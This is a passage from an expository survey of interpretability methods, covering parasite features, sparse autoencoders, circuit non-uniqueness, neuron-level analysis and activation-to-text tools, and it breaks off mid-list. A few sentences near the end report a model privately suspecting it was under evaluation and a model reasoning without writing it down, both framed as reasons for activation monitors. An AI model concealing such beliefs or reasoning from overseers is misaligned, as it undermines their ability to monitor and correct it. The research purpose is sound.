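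So the answer works well against maps that memorise, but less well against simple maps that give control and generalise to new words yet still misdescribe the network. Rotations and other linear maps can do this.

### The subspace illusion

The simplest linear intervention swaps the component of the activations along one direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and $v$ is a direction of length one, the result is

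$$h' = h_b + [(h_s - h_b)\cdot v]\,v$$

In 2024, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described how such a swap can create an illusion. The illusion needs two perpendicular directions. Activations differ between inputs along the first, but the difference doesn't affect later layers. A difference along the second direction, which they call dormant, would affect later layers, but the activations don't differ along it between inputs.

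Suppose a network's activations are $(a, d)$, where $a$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The verb depends only on $d$, which is 0 on every input, so the network can't use $a$ to choose a verb. Swapping the component along the 45-degree direction between the two axes, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a plural source $(1, 0)$ into a singular base $(-1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$. The swap has turned a difference in $a$ into a change in $d$, which changes the verb. Someone who sees only the input and the output would conclude that the network stores number along $v$ and uses it.

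Makelov and colleagues regard such a result as unfaithful because the swap exploits the network's null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied the same year (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers), arguing that a faithful representation may also lie partly in the null space. Suppose that a network represents plural as $(1, 1)$ and singular as $(-1, -1)$, while the verb depends only on the second coordinate. The diagonal is the natural description of how the network stores grammatical number, although later layers ignore the first coordinate. Swapping the component along the diagonal turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(1, 1)$, the same value that a plural subject produces.

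This reply shows that the null space is not a reliable mark of an illusion, but it doesn't make the two cases equivalent. When the network writes number along the diagonal, the coordinate that affects the verb varies with the subject in ordinary use. If $d$ is always 0 in ordinary use, it changes only when an experimenter intervenes. The cases therefore differ in whether the difference between inputs is connected to the effect on the output without an intervention.

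### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, build their account on this missing connection, and it covers cases in which neither direction is idle. They use two definitions:

- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by some property. Every input that has the property lies beyond a threshold on one side, and every input that lacks it lies beyond the same threshold on the other.
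- A **steering direction** controls an output. Activations far enough along it in one sense give one answer, and activations far enough in the opposite sense give another.

An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it links a discriminative direction to a steering direction even though the two operate independently in the network. The link makes differences in the property push the activations towards a different answer. Sutter and colleagues don't define independence exactly, but they give two signs, either of which they think is generally sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated things, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change the point along the steering direction where the answer switches.

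A toy case, again with invented numbers, shows how the link arises. Let the hidden state be $(g, n)$. The gender coordinate $g$ is 3 for women and −3 for men, and no later layer reads it. The number coordinate $n$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the verb is plural whenever $n$ is positive. Swap only the component along the 45-degree direction, as before:

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Verb |
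|---|---|---|---|
| "man" (−3, −1) | "woman" (3, −1) | (0, 2) | plural |
| "woman" (3, −1) | "man" (−3, −1) | (0, −4) | singular |

Both subjects are singular, so the base and source do not differ in number. But patching in a female subject makes the verb plural, and patching in a male subject makes it singular. This holds for every swap between male and female subjects, even if one or both are plural. The intervention therefore makes gender appear to control the verb, although the network never uses gender.

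A general linear map can produce the effect more neatly. Suppose the map describes the state with the coordinates $g$ and $n - g/3$, and the intervention swaps only $g$. For the singular man, $n - g/3$ is 0. Changing $g$ from −3 to 3 while holding $n - g/3$ at 0 raises $n$ to 1, so the state becomes (3, 1). With the ordinary coordinates $g$ and $n$, the same swap would leave $n$ unchanged and the verb would stay singular. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on what it holds fixed as much as on what it changes, and the alignment map determines both.

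Sutter and colleagues prove when a linear map can do this. Such a map can read the difference between source and base along one direction and write it along another. It has to write enough that the smallest difference between the two groups flips the answer, but so little that the largest difference within a group does not. Some amount satisfies both demands if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

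On the right, $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the guaranteed separation between the groups, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the point on the steering direction beyond which the answer is settled, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the furthest any input lies along that direction. On the left, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between an input and $\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction.

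A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify a small difference. A second theorem shows that rotations can find parasite features too, but only under stricter conditions, including that the groups be far apart. In the toy case, gender values of 3 and −3 are far enough apart for the 45-degree swap to work, but values of 1 and −1 would leave $n$ at exactly 0.

Both proofs also require the network to agree with the algorithm before any swap, a condition missing from the theorems. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because an algorithm that gives women plural verbs is already wrong about "The woman next to the counter", and swapping in another woman doesn't change that.

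### Agreement and addition in real models

In the agreement experiment, Sutter and colleagues looked for a map under which a subject's gender controls the number of the verb. No competent model of English works this way, so any success would have to come from something other than the network using gender to set the verb's number. They applied a rotation, then a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of those two.

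The swaps had strong effects in pythia-1b. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for the best rotation alone. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so the extra flexibility made no difference. The same method multiplied the odds by about 74 when the researchers trained it on actual number agreement.

This parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Addition is a more serious case because the proposed algorithm is plausible. To add two-digit numbers, a model might add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and keep a separate variable for whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama3.1-8b gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier work failed to find the carry variable with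 rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found it, with high accuracy on sums outside the training set.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that this variable is a parasite. First, they moved the activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed when activations were moved along the other. The activations for ordinary sums all lay in a region where moving them did not change the answer. With genuine subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

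They also removed the two dimensions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average (standard deviation 0.13). The drop is tiny, though slightly larger than expected from removing random dimensions. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so this test alone can't rule out that the model uses these dimensions.

The most persuasive evidence comes from training new maps so that swapping the carry would change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. For each version, we can write an algorithm that gives correct sums on ordinary inputs and differs from the others only in what happens when someone changes the carry. At most one of these ten algorithms could describe how Llama carries, yet the swaps succeeded for all of them. Llama may still have a carry variable,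 perhaps stored non-linearly, but the successful swaps are not good evidence for it.

These results also limit the answer that Geiger, Harding and Icard give to the theorem about unrestricted maps. Parasite features provide control, and they can generalise to new words. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from training. Patching a review of a breakfast into an equally favourable review of a concert was meant to make "negative" more likely. Across such swaps, the intended label became about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Allowing only linear translations therefore isn't enough to ensure that a matching algorithm is the one the network runs.

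### Activations the network never produces

Several of these swaps create states that no input would produce, such as (0, 2) in the toy case. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is. It compared natural activations, which arise from ordinary inputs, with activations after three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three moved the activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

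It is hard to swap coordinates between natural activations without leaving the region they occupy. Suppose that region is a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any natural region except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

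An intervention can move a state outside the natural distribution without undermining a claim about what the network does with the variable. If later layers ignore the unusual part of the state, it can't affect the output. Later layers might also respond only to whether a coordinate is positive or negative. Replacing a 5 with a 2 may then create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the network treats it like the original.

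The danger is what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary inputs of the relevant kind never activate but an intervention does. They construct a small network with three hidden units, in which any positive total means "class A". Natural examples of class A activate either the first unit or the second, and natural examples of class B activate none. The third unit computes

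$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

from the four activations below it, and this is zero for every natural example. One example of class B has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now has the value 0.5 and the other two are silent. The network answers "class A", as the researcher predicted, but by a route that no natural example takes.

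An intervention can also have an effect that tests miss if they cover too few contexts. When Grant and colleagues gave the network an additional context input, the patched state still led to "class A" as long as the context value was below 0.75. Above that, the network switched to a third class, which it never outputs on ordinary inputs while the value is below 1.

A report that describes only the intervention's effect, such as "Adding this vector makes the model answer A on these inputs", remains true whichever unit produces the effect. But the hidden pathway makes the result poor evidence for a claim about how the model ordinarily works, such as "The model decides between A and B by using this direction".

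Grant and colleagues add a term to the alignment map's training objective to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. The term pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the variable values the swap is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a related method that relied on this term alone produced maps that worked better on classes outside the training set.

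However, staying close to natural activations does not rule out parasites. The toy map that used $g$ and $n - g/3$ turned the singular man into (3, 1), which is the state for "women". Measuring the distance from the natural distribution would not detect a problem with that swap, because the state is natural even though a singular man would never produce it.

### Controls

Researchers can test the search on a target they know is false, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. They can run it on a network with random weights, or ask it to fit an algorithm that the network can't be using, such as one in which a carry adds 7. If the search scores almost as well on these controls as on the real target, the real score is little evidence that the network uses the variable. The controls also help researchers choose a map, because they show how well a map with a given amount of flexibility can score even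 when the network doesn't use the variable.

Another safeguard is to choose the direction without looking at the output. Distributed alignment search trains on the effects of its own swaps, so it can combine any two directions that together give the desired result. A probe trains only on properties of the input. In the toy case, a probe for gender could use $g$, and swapping $g$ while holding $n$ fixed would not change the verb. Hao and Linzen's reflection in BERT and the edits to the Othello board both used probes in this way, so it is harder to accuse them of parasitism. The protection is incomplete because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, a probe's direction might happen to steer an unrelated output.

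If the direction comes from a search over outputs, researchers can check where ordinary inputs lie along it. If the network uses the variable, inputs with different values of it should already lie in regions that produce different answers, as singular and plural subjects did in pythia-1b.

Ablating a variable can change a network's output even if the network doesn't use that variable. Removing the 45-degree component from the toy network turns the singular man's verb plural, because that component includes part of $n$. A researcher could easily mistake this for confirmation that the network uses the parasite. Ablation is more informative when it has little or no effect, as with addition, provided the researcher has also checked whether other parts of the network compensate.

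For hidden pathways, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations outside the null space, checking which units it switches on, and moving the patched state back among natural states to see whether the effect persists. In their example, the effect disappeared because the third unit turned off, so the network no longer output "class A". They also recommend repeating the intervention in different contexts, although nobody can test all of them.

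## Do features and circuits belong to the network or to the method?

Distributed alignment search starts from a variable the researcher has already proposed, while other methods generate their own candidates. A sparse autoencoder returns thousands of features, and an automated circuit search returns a set of components. These results may reflect the method more than the network if a second run returns different ones, or if the method returns equally convincing ones for a network that has learned nothing.

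### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts.

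It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one item in the dictionary, a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ is the strength of that item on this input. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. In the classic version, training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

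$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active items, and the researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this variant to a transformer trained on neural data.

This loss has no term for how later layers use the activations, so it can favour a misleading dictionary. Suppose a layer marks plural subjects with (1, 0) and the past tense with (0, 1), and later layers read the two coordinates separately. A plural subject in a past-tense sentence gives (1, 1). If every item has length one, a dictionary with one item for each property needs both items to produce this vector, with a total strength of 2. An extra item along the diagonal, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, can produce it alone with a strength of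 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours an item for "plural subject in the past tense", although the network never treats that combination as a unit.

The items have no names at first, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate each item most and writes a short description. A judge, often another model, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the item, and the accuracy of these predictions is the item's interpretability score. The score measures how well the description fits the item, so an item can score perfectly even if later layers don't use it.

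### The same scores without any learning

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The autoencoders still found apparently interpretable features, and the automated scores did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find an item that is active on "cabinets", and the description "the word 'cabinets'" will predict its activity well. The description is true, but the regularity comes from the text, so the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything. An item active on plural subjects and silent on plural attractors would be much harder to get from random weights. An average score over thousands of items can hide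 the difference between these two kinds of item.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar failure in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

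The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. It averages the activations over each of 300 film-review sentences and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the review's sentiment. Some correlations pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 20 directions in each of 12 layers, for example, about 12 of the 240 correlations should pass by chance. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

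A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. It doesn't remove effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network, and *Dead Salmons* regards these as the harder cases. Its remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised versions of itself. A simple test runs the same analysis on $N$ random networks, counts the number $m$ that score at least as high as the trained one, and computes

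$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+N}$$

If none of 99 random networks reaches the trained network's score, $p$ is 0.01. With a single random network, $p$ can't fall below 0.5, so one baseline run can raise the suspicion that a result comes from the method but can't rule it out. For probes, *Dead Salmons* reports that testing against random networks removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller.

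The choice of baseline matters because randomising every weight also destroys the word embeddings. To test whether the middle layers compute a feature, a researcher could randomise only one block of the network. Partly trained checkpoints could show when the feature appeared. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to build a brain that lacks only the mechanism in question.

### Dictionaries that disagree

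Even for a trained network, two dictionaries can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose studied the simplest case, where the autoencoders differ only in their random initialization. The network is the same each time, so differences in the network can't explain differences between the dictionaries.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders could yield a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. To check completeness, they moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. Some of the added items contributed information the smaller dictionary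 lacked, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

To check whether the items were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder matrix of the first, which had to rebuild each item from a few others. Items often decomposed into combinations of items from a smaller dictionary, as one would expect if the sparsity objective rewards compounds like "plural subject in the past tense". A larger dictionary therefore finds things that a smaller one misses but may also merge things that the smaller one separates. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units with other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

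Two dictionaries can differ in their individual items but agree on the subspace those items span. Suppose one run returns the directions $u$ and $v$, and another returns $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. No item in the first dictionary matches one in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. Ablating that plane has the same effect whichever dictionary is used to find it, but the effect of ablating "the first item" depends on the dictionary. Comparing dictionaries item by item would miss the shared plane, so researchers should also compare the subspaces that groups of items span.

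### Six circuits in four units

Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively for explanations of a fixed behaviour and, according to *Dead Salmons*, found many mutually incompatible ones, even in random networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the result as a many-to-many relation, in which one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This happens whether the researcher starts from the algorithm or from the circuit.

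An invented network with four hidden units shows how easily this happens. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is greater than 0.5. The first two units count the inputs that are on and cancel the count if it reaches two. The other two check for "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". Either pair can do the task alone.

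A researcher might define a circuit as a set of units that still gives the right answers when all the others are set to zero. Six of the 15 non-empty sets pass this test. Two of the six, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$, are minimal, which means that removing any unit makes them fail. They share no units and suggest different algorithms, so two researchers could each publish a minimal circuit and disagree about how the network works.

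*Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many models fit the data equally well, as may happen when a sparse autoencoder could use many different dictionaries. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only small probes, but they need more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

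The four-unit network illustrates this. Removing $h_2$ makes the network answer "yes" when both inputs are on, because nothing cancels $h_1$ any more. The first pair therefore affects the answer too, and $\{h_3, h_4\}$ is not the whole mechanism. When $h_1$ and $h_2$ are removed together, the network still answers correctly. A description of both pairs explains every result. The ambiguity came from asking only which sets were sufficient.

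### Explanations as estimates

*Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat every explanation as an estimate, like an average computed from a sample. On this account, an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the network to answer a certain range of questions. Researchers have to state what those questions are, which kinds of surrogate they allow, and how they measure a surrogate's errors.

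For Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, the questions are about what happens to the verb when someone ablates or swaps components on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet". The permitted surrogates are sets of neurons and attention heads, and their error is the difference in the agreement gap. Once researchers have stated the questions, the permitted surrogates and the error measure, they can report how much the circuit changes with a new sample of sentences and whether a random network yields an equally good circuit.

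The paper also separates problems that need different remedies. A feature that appears with one seed but not another may be an estimation error, and more data or runs can help. If even the best sparse dictionary reconstructs the activations poorly, the chosen kind of explanation is wrong for the network. The paper lists two further problems: incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and measurements that don't match the claim. Joshi and colleagues address this mismatch by asking researchers to name their estimand.

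*Dead Salmons* describes mechanistic interpretability as committed to a kind of scientific realism that seeks the one true algorithm. The paper prefers a pragmatic standard, which judges explanations by how well they support prediction and control. Readers can accept its statistical advice without accepting this philosophy. A realist has just as much reason to check a random network, because an explanation that fits a network with no relevant mechanism is false on any view.

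### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

If several interpretations fit one network, researchers need a way to tell when two of them differ in substance. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test applies this principle to pairs of networks without anyone having to write down an algorithm.

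The test first makes variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then asks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other more accurately. If the two networks share an interpretation, their own variants should win only about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ wins for the networks' own variants, the score is

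$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The score is 1 if the variants win half of the comparisons and 0 if they win all of them.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each algorithm had 100 variants, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored highly. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

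They then studied indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit and the Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-2.8b matched Pythia-160M, so a researcher might analyse the small model and apply the interpretation to one more than ten times its size.

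This doesn't escape the problem of non-uniqueness entirely. Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which components were unimportant when making the variants. In the four-unit network, someone who believed that $\{h_3, h_4\}$ was the whole circuit would think it safe to change $h_2$, and the resulting "variant" would give wrong answers. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one leads to pathological results. Their test can show that two networks work alike at that level, but not which level is the right one.

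### The case for individual neurons

Studying neurons avoids one source of disagreement, because neurons exist before anyone trains a dictionary. Their axes are also not arbitrary, because the non-linear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. So the network's computation depends on which directions are the neurons. The residual stream has no non-linear step that singles out its axes in this way.

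The usual objection is that neurons are unintelligible. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to retrieve later. Cammarata now says that nothing downstream reads that combination of neurons.

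Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original layer hard to interpret.

Cammarata's figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which each neuron's positive and negative activations count as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

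Part of the change comes from what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, while Cammarata sees one job that expanded in understandable steps. The essay notes that the percentages depend on such decisions and on how weak an activation the auditor still examines. The essay is informal, and its 90% figure is a rough indication.

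In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer a different way of deciding what belongs together. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they looked at what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a prompt calls for the name of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it calls for the evangelist John. Its inputs look like a random mixture, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when it fires didn't mention the name.

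Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in recipes and an unrelated one in legal contracts. The result is strongest as evidence that a neuron's effect on a given input is not an unreadable blend. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

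*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described what they found. With only a description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient, because even the vague label "chemistry" would distinguish passages that activate a neuron for acids from random text. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

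The same model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%, so an explanation of what the model does on one token could leave out most neurons.

A reply on LessWrong shows how much this depends on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is clear, explaining a single token may therefore involve more neurons in larger models.

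The reply also found that neurons within an expert look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Neurons also compare well with the dictionaries meant to replace them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and uses them to trace causally effective circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

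Together, the 2026 results undermine the main reason for assuming that interpretation must begin with a learned dictionary, but they don't show that neurons are the only correct units. Although a neuron belongs to the network in a way that a dictionary item doesn't, redundant circuits can consist entirely of neurons, as they did in the four-unit network.

### Turning activations into text

Another family of tools describes an activation in words instead of as a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser learns to turn an activation vector into text, and the reconstructor learns to turn that text back into the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with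 a paragraph of English in place of the list $z$.

The training does not explicitly reward the text for being true. Suppose the verbaliser always mentioned the sea when a subject was plural. The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activation perfectly, while a human reader would conclude that the activation represented the sea. Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but that information may differ from what the words ordinarily mean. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may add details that are merely plausible, much as a powerful probe can compute a property itself.

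The text therefore needs checking by other means. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' quantitative tests, the explanations became more informative during training for all three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the context implied it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, explanations indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such findings with those from other interpretability techniques and with the effects of varying the prompt. In a separate benchmark, agents were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the explanations.

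These checks support particular findings better than they support the method in general. If an explanation includes the claim that a model suspects it is being tested, an experimenter can remove the signs of a test from the prompt and see whether the explanation and the behaviour both change. This gives little support to unchecked claims in the same explanation.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an intermediate activation makes the model more disposed to produce. It uses one linear map per layer, found by averaging the effects of small changes over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average. Their improved version groups the activations, fits a map to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It also filters out spurious words and recovers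 the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what neurons add to the residual stream, so their account of the network's own units also depends on a fitted tool.

These tools matter more as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining networks and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

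### What disagreement refutes

Suppose a researcher can read the subject's number and switch the verb between singular and plural with either of two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-70m, but must use different items in each. Both results fit the claim that this layer carries the subject's number and that the model uses it, but the second result doesn't fit the claim that item 4,012 in the first dictionary is *the* plural feature. If the items from both dictionaries span the same plane in activation space, that plane is a better candidate for what represents the subject's number than any single item.

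A claim about representation can be true even if the network has redundant circuits. Each kidney has the function of filtering blood, even though a person can live with one. Similarly, if training strengthened two routes from the subject to the verb because both improved the model's predictions, then on the function-based view a state in each route can represent the subject's number. Finding the second route does refute the claim that the first is the model's only mechanism for agreement.

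This defence requires the competing accounts to make compatible predictions. If one predicts that removing a unit will change the answer and another predicts that it won't, they can't both be right, and the experiment should decide between them. The defence also doesn't help when a random network gives the same result, because it only addresses evidence that supports too many decompositions, and here the evidence doesn't show that the trained network learned the feature.

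A unique decomposition wouldn't settle what its parts represent. People who agree that the neuron in Llama is a real unit and that it adds "John" in both contexts could still disagree about whether it represents a name, or a password cracker in one context and an evangelist in the other.

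## Do representational claims predict behaviour on new inputs?

If a state represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, it should do so in sentences nobody has tried yet, including questions, long sentences and text full of typing errors. The model should also tend to get the verb wrong when the state represents the wrong number. Geiger, Harding and Icard relied on predictions of this kind in their reply to the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps.

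New inputs can separate real variables from overfitted ones because several properties usually go together in any one collection of sentences. Suppose the subject comes just before the verb in every sentence used to find a direction. A direction for the subject's grammatical number and one for the latest noun's number then predict the verb equally well. On "The keys next to the counter", they give different predictions, and only the direction the model uses will keep predicting the model's verb. The new inputs have to change something the proposed variable should ignore. New examples of the same kind aren't enough, since parasite features also worked on unfamiliar words.

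### Predicting a model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They used distributed alignment search to locate variables on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts so that the task stayed the same but the model made more errors, and checked which internal signals still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

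Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. In one task, the model names the country a city is in, and the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a new prompt, for example with "Japan".
2. The researchers copy the country variable from that run into runs on several other prompts, all of which the model normally answers correctly.
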